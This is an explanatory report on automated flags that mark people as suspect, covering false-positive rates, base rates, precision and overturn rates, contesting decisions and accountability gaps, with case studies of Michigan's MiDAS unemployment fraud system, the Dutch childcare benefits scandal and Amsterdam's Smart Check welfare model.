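# Automated flags on people's conduct: errors, appeals and accountability

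## How an automated flag works, how often it is wrong and what contesting it requires

An automated flag is a computer system's output that marks a person, or something the person has done, as suspect. Welfare agencies use flags to choose which claims to investigate for fraud, and banks use them to find suspicious payments. Social media platforms remove posts and close accounts based on flags, and AI companies use them to find customers who misuse their models. The system, or monitor, checks people's records or behaviour against a rule or a risk score. Some monitors only pass a case to a human investigator, while others act at once and the person can object only afterwards.

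### From data to penalty

Amsterdam's attempt to screen welfare applications shows the usual stages of an automated flag. The city built a learned risk model, which infers from past cases what tends to go with a violation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model's code and results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model combined 15 features of each applicant's circumstances and behaviour into a risk score. Applications that scored above the threshold of 0.56 were flagged, meaning they were referred to an investigator. Nobody lost a benefit through the flag alone, but the investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the home, and such an investigation can be traumatic even when it finds nothing. Any refusal came after this review, and the applicant could appeal only after a refusal.

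Facebook usually imposes the penalty first, and a user who disagrees has to complain to have the decision reviewed. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), a filing under the European Union's Digital Services Act, counts 23.8 million removals of ordinary user content in the EU between January and June 2025, 19.3 million of them automated.

The same filing describes three kinds of monitor, which go wrong in different ways. A rate limit is a fixed rule that stops accounts from posting or acting faster than a set speed. It is aimed at bots but also stops unusually busy people. Matching technology compares new posts with a list of items that Meta has already judged to break its policies, so one wrong entry leads to a wrong flag on every copy of that item. Welfare agencies also match data, usually by comparing a claim with records from another database, and the typical mistake is to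 use a record that is out of date or belongs to someone else with the same name. Learned models can catch violations that are not on any list, but they also learn the mistakes in their training examples. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels on those cases left room for subjective judgment.

The newest kind of classifier is a general-purpose language model. An operator gives it a policy in ordinary words and has it judge whether a message or post breaks that policy. Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that in one test such models detected fake celebrity accounts better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers. By the time of its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta had begun to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement. A wrong flag from a language model can be hard to trace because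 there may be no list entry to correct and no short set of features to inspect.

When a monitor produces a score, somebody has to choose the threshold at which it flags someone. A lower threshold flags more violators but also more innocent people. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats this as an ethical choice, because it sets how many false accusations the decision maker will accept to catch violators. Better data can reduce mistakes at a given threshold, but people still have to judge how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed violation.

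Human review is supposed to catch mistaken flags that the threshold lets through, but it does so only if the reviewer forms an independent view. Deference means accepting a flag without forming one. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias and have studied it in experiments. A reviewer who has a long queue and can't see the underlying records has little to go on except the score.

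### Four outcomes and the base rate

Every check ends in one of four ways. The monitor flags a violation (a true positive), flags an innocent case (a false positive, or wrong flag), passes an innocent case (a true negative) or misses a violation (a false negative). Suppose a welfare agency checks 1,000,000 claims and 1% are fraudulent, which is the base rate, the share of all checked cases that are violations. The monitor catches 90% of the fraud and flags 5% of the honest claims.

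| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All claims | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that get a flag, here 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15%. An honest claimant has a one in twenty chance of being flagged, yet about 85% of the people flagged are honest, because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1 and 5% of them is 49,500 people.

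With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of violations that the monitor catches and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Cutting the false positive rate *f* from 5% to 1% leaves 9,900 wrong flags and 9,000 right ones. Precision rises to about 48%, so a flag is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. To reach 90% precision at this base rate, the agency would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. It could also use the original monitor on a group with a higher rate of fraud. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, precision would be about 67% even with a 5% false positive rate. An agency can therefore learn little about precision in one population from a figure measured in another.

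Accuracy, the share of all checks that come out right, hides most of this. The original monitor is about 95% accurate, while one that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate. The figures that platforms reported to the EU for the second half of 2025, collected in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), show a similar problem. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its moderation of user content, but its recall, the share of violations caught, was 0.15%. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, which must be rounded, since it also reported precision of 96% and recall of 52%. The paper found uneven compliance with the reporting rules, so these numbers are a poor basis for ranking platforms, but they show that a system can report high accuracy and still miss many violations.

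Amsterdam's results could support a claim of bias against either Dutch or non-Dutch applicants, depending on whether the measure is the false positive rate or precision. In one set of results for the city's original model, the model flagged 43.88% of non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation, compared with 25.86% of Dutch ones. But 39.60% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.33% for non-Dutch applicants. The published figures imply that roughly 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants merited investigation. A higher base rate like this raises precision, even when the model flags a larger share of the people who did not merit investigation.

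More than half the cases in the training data for Amsterdam's model were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. This mismatch in base rates damages calibration. When a monitor is well calibrated, about 70% of the cases it scores at 70% prove to be violations. A score of 0.56 is a 56% probability only if the calibration is good. In the live pilot, too many people scored above the threshold for a flag, and Lighthouse Reports judged that a higher threshold would easily have fixed that part of the problem.

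### Four meanings of "error rate"

When an agency or company announces an error rate, it may be dividing any of several counts by any of several totals.

| Measure | Count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Wrong flags | All innocent cases |
| Share of flags that are wrong | Wrong flags | All flags |
| Overturn rate | Appeals won | All decided appeals |
| Audit reversal rate | Flags that auditors reverse | All flags that auditors check |

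The original monitor in the worked example has a false positive rate of 5%, but about 85% of its flags are wrong, and a press office could truthfully publish either figure. Meta has published both kinds of figure in one paragraph. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, which means about one removal in ten was a mistake. It also reported that fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of content produced were removed by mistake. The second figure is close to a false positive rate because nearly everything people post is innocent. It helps in judging the burden on users as a whole, but is of almost no use to someone whose post has just been removed.

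Overturn rates are the figures outsiders can most often get, and the hardest to interpret. American health insurance offers a clear example, though the disputed decision there is a refusal of care and involves no accusation of misconduct. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a review by the US health department's inspector general, examined 19 private insurers' refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all refusals. The appeals provide no evidence about the other 82%, which nobody appealed. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations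 in 2024* reports a similar pattern across all services, with 11.5% of refusals appealed and 80.7% of those appeals wholly or partly successful.

An overturn rate overstates the share of wrong flags when the people with the strongest cases are the ones who appeal, or when reviewers restore accounts out of goodwill or because of evidence that did not exist at the time of the flag. It understates the share when reviewers defer to the monitor, or when wrongly flagged people give up while real violators appeal because they have nothing to lose. The overturn rate alone does not show which of these effects is larger. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed, or about 50 million. This does not mean that 30% of all moderation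 decisions were wrong.

Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 show how widely measures of error can differ. Users filed 2.25 million complaints about removed content, and Meta restored 786,034 items, equal to 35% of the complaints (the overturn rate) but only 3.3% of the removals. Meta's own estimates of precision for the second half of 2025, 96% for automated moderation in the EU and more than 90% for Facebook worldwide, suggest that between 4% and 10% of removals were wrong. The periods and regions do not match exactly, but the figures fit the expected pattern, in which the overturn rate overstates the share of removals that were wrong and the share of removals restored understates it. Meta cautions that not all restored items were errors and not all errors lead to a restoration. The overturn rate varied by subject, from about 12% of complaints over hateful conduct to 94% of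 those over cybersecurity.

Successful appeals do have one solid use. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, show that they set a minimum for the number of wrong removals. Let *R* be the number of removals that a platform reversed on appeal and *ε* the share of those reversals that did not correct a genuine mistake. The number of wrong removals *F* then satisfies:

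$$F \ge (1-\varepsilon)R$$

The minimum error rate holds regardless of who appeals, though it is less informative when wrongly flagged people don't. In the paper's example, a platform promises that at most 3% of removals will be wrong, makes one million removals and reverses 47,000. It has broken its promise unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were unjustified. The reversals must come from the same removals that the platform is counting, but Facebook's 786,034 restorations include some that answer complaints from earlier periods, so 3.3% is only a rough guide. The method can't show that a platform's error rate is low, because a platform can reduce its reversals by refusing more appeals.

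In an audit, reviewers re-examine a sample of decisions. If the sample is drawn at random from all flags, the share that auditors reverse is an estimate of the share that are wrong, including flags that nobody contested. An audit of flags alone cannot find violations that the monitor missed. Auditors who share the monitor's rulebook and training may also repeat its mistakes, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that EU rules require platforms to report "accuracy" but do not define it, so a platform may calculate it from a random sample or from complaint outcomes, and that a platform using complaint outcomes can improve its score by granting fewer complaints.

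### What contesting a flag requires

Suppose an agency stops a woman's benefit because a data match shows wages that she did not declare. She may want an explanation, such as "a payroll record shows earnings in March". She may want to know how to qualify again, perhaps by declaring future earnings within a week. Researchers call this recourse, and it assumes that the decision was right. Or she may want the decision reversed because the payroll record belongs to another person with her name. Neither an explanation nor recourse provides this, so she needs to contest the decision. Contesting a flag or decision means arguing that it is wrong and having someone with the power to reverse it consider the argument.

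Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision maker to reverse a decision, even by its own standards. The first is wrong data, if correcting them would have changed the outcome. The second is evidence that the system did not use, such as the drafts and version history of an essay that a detector has flagged as cheating. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and models that perform equally well overall can give different results for the same person. If 70 of 100 such models would flag the woman and 30 would clear her, a model picked at random from that set has at least about a 30% chance of misjudging what her data support. This assumes that her data are correct and that the agency has no good reason to prefer the model it used. Such disagreement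 is weaker evidence than proof of a wrong record, because it shows that an equally good model could have given a different result but not whether the decision was wrong. She also could not produce this evidence herself, because the agency would have to train the other models and tell her the result.

Many challenges seem to fail for lack of access to evidence. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a person who learns that "your risk score was 0.73" but can neither check the calculation nor compare it with anyone else's. Stewart assembled 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Of the resolved cases, challengers with at least partial access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those without it won 1 of 11. Stewart concedes that this contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, strong cases are more likely to win access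 in the first place, and one researcher did all the coding. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access because American law shields platforms from liability. Still, it is difficult to see how the woman in the example could win without seeing the payroll record.

She also needs notice, since a person who does not know about a flag cannot answer it, and reasons specific enough to answer. She needs time to collect documents before the penalty does lasting harm. Her appeal has to reach a reviewer who has the power to reverse the decision, will look at her evidence, and will judge it by a known standard. If she wins, she needs her money back and her record corrected. Stewart's list of failures includes the credit bureau that admits a mistake but does not correct the file.

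### Who answers for a wrong flag

An accountability gap exists when a wrong flag harms someone and no person or body has to explain, correct or compensate for it. It can arise without anyone behaving badly, because the work behind a flag is usually spread across several organisations. In the payroll example, an employer or tax office supplied the record, a software company built the matching system, the welfare agency operated it, and a caseworker reviewed the match. Each can truthfully tell the woman that part of the problem lies elsewhere. The supplier can correct the record but cannot restore her benefit. The agency can restore it, but the flag may return with the next data delivery if nobody corrects the source. The software company can tighten the matching rule but may never hear of the case, and the caseworker may have followed instructions exactly.

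The nursing-care refusals are a real example of this kind of division. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests that HHS OIG reviewed. It refused 14% of them, while insurers refused 11% of the requests they handled themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. HHS OIG questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly. It recommended that the federal agency in charge of Medicare collect data identifying the contractor behind each decision and act on the causes of the reversals. The agency did not explicitly agree or disagree.

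## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer program to find people guilty of unemployment fraud, fine them and start collecting the money, often without an official reviewing the case. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, handled claims for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. It applied fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, and did not learn from past cases. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed.

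The agency was under financial pressure to find more fraud. Carr recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because doing so seemed too harsh on claimants.

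### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

A case usually began when a former employer disputed a claim, or when someone's benefits did not fit the wages that employers had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so MiDAS divided the quarter's wages by 13. Judge Alice Batchelder explained the effect in her dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a later appeal in the same lawsuit. Suppose a woman draws benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. Spread over the quarter, her pay looks like $100 a week, even in the January weeks when she had no work. For Khadija Cole, a plaintiff in the lawsuit, the agency recorded wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

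MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud" or describe the mismatch. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, and then why they believed they were entitled to benefits. For the second question they could choose "Other" or one of seven specific answers, none of which was that they had been eligible. Under the logic trees, answering "no" to the first question made no difference. Three of the specific answers led to a fraud finding: "I needed the money" and two about someone else having filed or reported for them. The other four led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding, and only "Other" took the case out of the automated process.

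People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally deceived the agency. Fraud requires intent, but the program had no means of assessing it. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automated fraud findings rested on a failure to reply.

After a fraud finding, MiDAS issued three notices, two of them with the same title and form number. In these notices, the agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Interest accrued at 1% a month. The agency claimed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties from Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named. People had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and if that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

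Many people never saw the questionnaire or the notices. MiDAS searched six years back, so it often flagged people who had long since stopped claiming. Some got only a generic email telling them to check an online account they no longer used. For others, MiDAS sent the letter to an old address in its database. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and the agency did not follow them up. Michelle Davison gave the agency her new address by phone in December 2014, but it never resent the questionnaire. The notices included a phone number for questions, but the state's Auditor General found that more than 90% of calls to it went unanswered.

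The agency argued in its defence that people had a duty to keep checking their online accounts. Its spokeswoman told Northern Express, for *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016), that it encouraged former recipients to do so for up to six years, the period in which it could charge them with fraud. But it sent the later demands for money by post. Mark Risk, a lawyer who represented accused people, recalled that when he asked a caseworker why, she said people weren't looking at their online accounts.

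MiDAS also lacked records that the agency had already received. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation carried by Government Technology, cited internal documents and appeal decisions suggesting that some data was lost in the move from a 30-year-old mainframe. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that the transfer had failed. Robert Kester had correctly reported quitting his job, but MiDAS still issued a fraud finding against him. A judge threw it out in April 2014 and blamed a "glitch". Another claimant faxed in a form, but it went into a document store that MiDAS could not read. Judges had been pointing out missing records for more than a year before the agency stopped the automated findings.

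### How many findings were wrong

In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that 93% of the cases the state had re-examined were wrong. The 93% applies only to 22,427 findings that the program had made by itself, not to all 53,633. The state's unemployment agency did the re-examination, although Batchelder's dissent attributes it to the Auditor General. The agency later reviewed every finding from the period that nobody had appealed, and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

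| Fraud findings re-examined | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Program alone, completed review (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff involved, partial review (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Staff involved, completed review (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The completed review covered 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people, and the agency reversed about 44,100 of them, or 70%. It upheld about 15% of the findings made by the program alone and 56% of those where staff took part. The review included every unappealed finding, so these rates do not depend on who chose to complain, but the agency was judging its own work. It noted that most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. They might still have to repay the benefits, but would not owe a penalty of up to four times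 that amount.

The gap between 85% and 44% is weaker evidence for human review than it looks. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and staff who made fraud findings applied the same logic trees. It is also unclear how much they did in each case. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Kristen Mendyk, another of the people who sued. But in the case log, her cases went from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., in steps labeled "batch", which means they were automatic.

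The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the first 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement by reason. In 72% of them, the original finding came from averaging wages over the quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Caseworkers did little to prevent these errors because the agency's own rule was wrong. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do, so some reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence. In another 15%, the agency learned something new once it reached the claimant.

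Earlier appeals had produced similar results. In February 2016 the Auditor General found that judges had affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% includes findings that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so it doesn't show how many people were innocent. Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases from the period. The great majority of accused people never appealed, and the later review showed that most of them had been wrongly accused too.

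### What an appeal was like

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He did everything the agency asked and protested on time. The hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. The agency did not look at the information he had supplied until September, when it declared its findings "null and void". It later returned the money.

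The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases that April. People who got a hearing often arrived without knowing what they had to disprove. Theresa Martin's part-time job paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. She had received about $2,000 in benefits, and the state demanded $9,000. Martin learned the details of the accusation only after a year and a half, when a judge dismissed it almost immediately. She then had to phone the agency every day to get back the $5,200 it had already collected.

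Michigan Public reported that revenue from penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund that holds this money to balance the state budget.

### The lawsuits

The first federal lawsuit, *Zynda*, began in April 2015, and the agency stopped making automated fraud findings that August. In November the Department of Labor reported that the agency's practices had broken federal law in six ways. The state settled *Zynda* in early 2017, agreeing to suspend collection and to review the old findings. In January 2017 the governor signed a law banning fraud findings without human verification (Associated Press, 2017). The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, moved to "special projects" the same month. The completed review led to $20.8 million in refunds, but compensation for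 the harm took much longer.

Bauserman sued the agency in September 2015. The state first argued that he had sued too late. The Court of Appeals agreed, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the state on this point in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. It held that the six-month time limit ran from the day the agency first took someone's money, not from the day of the fraud notice. Bauserman's claim could therefore proceed, but the ruling excluded everyone whose money the agency had first taken before March 9, 2015, six months before he sued. The state then argued that he could not claim damages because unemployment law already offered other remedies. In 2022 the court ruled four to three that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process, which broadly means notice and a fair hearing. It did not decide whether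 MiDAS had violated that right, because at that stage it had to assume that the allegations were true.

The state agreed to pay $20 million that October. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* called this fair compensation and acknowledged that the 2019 ruling had reduced the number of people eligible. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued and over ten years after MiDAS began. Bridge Michigan put the number of people covered at about 3,200, an average of $6,250 each before any legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all get back more than they had lost. Tens of thousands of others received at most a refund. The cut-off excluded many of the people MiDAS affected first, including Mendyk, who first lost money in May 2014, ten months before the cut-off.

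The plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, filed in federal court in March 2017, sued individual officials and contractors. Officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim proceed on the allegation that the agency had cut off benefits and seized money without a prior hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, because it would have had to determine what notice each person received. In 2021, it then found that the forms did not adequately inform people of the accusation. It dismissed several officials from the case but kept Moffett-Massey and her adviser, Stephen Geskey.

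In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit gave both officials immunity, by two votes to one. By then the case concerned four women who had stopped receiving benefits before the fraud findings and lost money only months or years after the agency had issued notices with a right of appeal. The majority knew of no earlier ruling against such a procedure and did not decide whether it was constitutional. It agreed that a program should not make findings about a person's intent, and wrote that the unanswered phones and undelivered notices "may bring shame to the Agency". But nobody had produced evidence linking the two officials to these failures. In dissent, Batchelder wrote that the harm occurred when the agency issued the fraud finding, and that a jury should decide whether the questionnaire had given people a fair chance to respond before then. Her argument fits the way MiDAS worked, since most people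 had lost by default before they knew of any accusation.

Among the plaintiffs, Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency, and Mendyk admitted misreporting her wages, though she said it was a mistake. During their bankruptcies, Mendyk and Cole both signed settlements admitting fraud.

The contractors blamed the state. FAST Enterprises, which configured the software, argued that it had only followed the agency's instructions. CSG had recommended the wage averaging, but also that an examiner review each decision and that the questionnaire make clear it was about fraud. The agency adopted the averaging and ignored both safeguards. In 2020 the district court kept the two companies in the case because their work had contributed to the alleged harm, a much easier standard to meet than liability. The claims against the companies were still pending when the officials won immunity.

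### Fraud flags after 2015

In April 2016, after staff had taken over fraud decisions from the automated system, another state audit found that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before making them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

Michigan kept using MiDAS. Real fraud surged during the pandemic, and the agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, which covers a December 2023 audit, reports that the agency had closed 72.7% of these, partly through rules built into MiDAS. In nearly 80% of the investigations still open, the agency had paid nothing on the claim, so a flag could hold up someone's money without a finding of fraud. The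 published figures do not show how many of those claimants were honest.

The auditors also found that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time, which they blamed on faulty programming. In its formal reply, *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the agency partially agreed and said the shortcomings were more than three years old. By then it had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS, at a cost that its director, Julia Dale, had put at $78 million. Dale said in January 2024 that the new system should be fully working by 2025.

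## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as suspected fraudsters and demanded back money the state had paid towards their childcare. It used a machine-learning risk model to pick claims for officials to check, unlike in Michigan, where determinations of guilt were automated. Most of the damage came afterwards, from officials' actions, the law and court rulings. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. By then Amsterdam was already designing Smart Check, its risk model for welfare applications, and wanted to prove that such a system could be fair.

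### How parents became suspects

The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, using parents' own estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settled the amount afterwards, so honest parents often had something to correct. From 2013 the model, trained on past claims, scored applications for the risk that they were incorrect, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why a claim had scored highly. Without that information, they could not have explained the score to a parent.

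One of the model's features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had used this feature from March 2016 to October 2018, and judged its use discriminatory. The tax authority had a reason to check residence status, because foreign parents qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, but nationality is a poor indicator of residence status. Officials also used nationality outside the model when they searched for organised fraud.

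Many families came under suspicion without being given a risk score. An anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families in one of these investigations.

The tax authority also kept a secret list, the Fraud Signalling Facility, where staff recorded tips, requests from other agencies and their own suspicions. This database made no predictions, but an entry could work like a permanent flag. The list held about 270,000 people when the authority shut it down in February 2020, and nobody had told them they were on it. That total is not a count of childcare cases, because the list covered income tax as well as benefits. The data protection regulator found that the list contained wrong and outdated information, and that being on it could prevent people from getting a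 payment plan or debt relief.

Parents had little chance to defend themselves. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, the government lists five signs that officials treated a parent with bias:

- They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- They demanded too broad a range of documents.
- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
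- They noticed that information was missing but did not ask for it.
- They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. The tax authority read the law as requiring it to reclaim the whole year's benefit if parents could not prove they had paid their full share, so a gap of a few hundred euros could become a debt of more than ten thousand. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading until October 2019. Parents who appealed before then faced judges who had already decided the main legal question against them. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed the government, parliament and the courts.

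Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an algorithm as having had "a leading role" in the scandal. That fairly describes how officials chose many of the claims to review, but explains much less about the harm. The model had no part in the repayment law, and a parent whom officials had picked at random would have faced the same demand. Removing the nationality feature would have changed who came under suspicion, but the repayment rules would have been just as harsh.

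### The count of victims and the state of compensation

When the cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, it expected several thousand. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the official count in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026). The government had made 43,301 payments of at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, was a lawyer at the tax authority in 2017, when she warned in an internal memo that the authority had wronged parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo.

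About 14,740 of the recognised victims, a third of the total, had failed a first, quicker check and were recognised only after a full assessment, which gave staff more time and information and parents more room to tell their story. Applicants had also filed 19,903 objections to compensation decisions, and the government had dealt with 11,200 of them. Of the objections that received a formal ruling, 37% succeeded at least in part. That figure excludes nearly half of the completed objections, which ended without a ruling, for example because the two sides settled.

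At least 20,000 of the parents recognised as victims may not have been victims, according to sources in an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises. The government had assumed that the tax authority stopped these parents' benefits without first sending a letter, which would have left them no chance to respond. But the tax authority had a record of the letters, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that it was accurate. According to the sources, successive state secretaries had blocked the use of this record, and those in charge feared being accused of unfairness again.

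Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She said the record proves only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent responded, and that a parent could be a victim on several grounds. Her points are a good reason not to subtract 20,000 from the total, but a weaker reason for having ignored the record during the assessments, especially as the ministry uses it when parents object or go to court. Palmen has ruled out reassessing everyone, so the true number of victims will probably remain unknown.

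The basic payment does not cover every loss. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had asked for compensation for additional damage, and the ministry expected about 26,000 to do so. The ministry was moving people out of one committee's queue because clearing it would have taken at least ten to twenty years. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. But according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), a foundation that handles many of the claims was completing about 300 a month in September and needed to complete at least 675. Parents who find the standard amounts too low can ask for an individual calculation, but they must make a plausible case that the benefit dispute caused their loss.

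Children's claims are at an earlier stage. Some families had lost custody of their children, and the government had promised to reassess the files on these removals. In September, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the reassessment would not happen for now. In November, a court in The Hague held in an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards one victim's children and could have foreseen the harm (van Arendonk, *Rechter oordeelt*, 2026). Three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling the following week (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

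### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were sending some welfare applications to investigators, and more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped that Smart Check, a model, would flag fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

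The 15 features included an applicant's earlier benefit claims, total assets and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a machine-learning model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff can see what raised a score.

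Rotterdam had been much less careful. Between 2017 and 2021 it used a machine-learning model with 315 inputs to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The inputs included age, gender, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' impressions of them. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) found that the model discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, and experts judged it little better than random selection. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

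Amsterdam left nationality out of its model, but the model could still learn bias from its training labels. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, in which the city's own staff had decided what counted as a problem. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam research lab that the city consulted, warned about such historical data. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group was more likely to commit fraud.

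The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents people on benefits, did not. After hearing its objections, the city cut the number of features and removed age, but in March 2022 the committee called for an end to the experiment. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

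The base rate supports the council's argument. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, only about 36% of the flags from the monitor in the earlier worked example would be correct. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest errors, which can leave people in debt later.

### The bias tests and the correction

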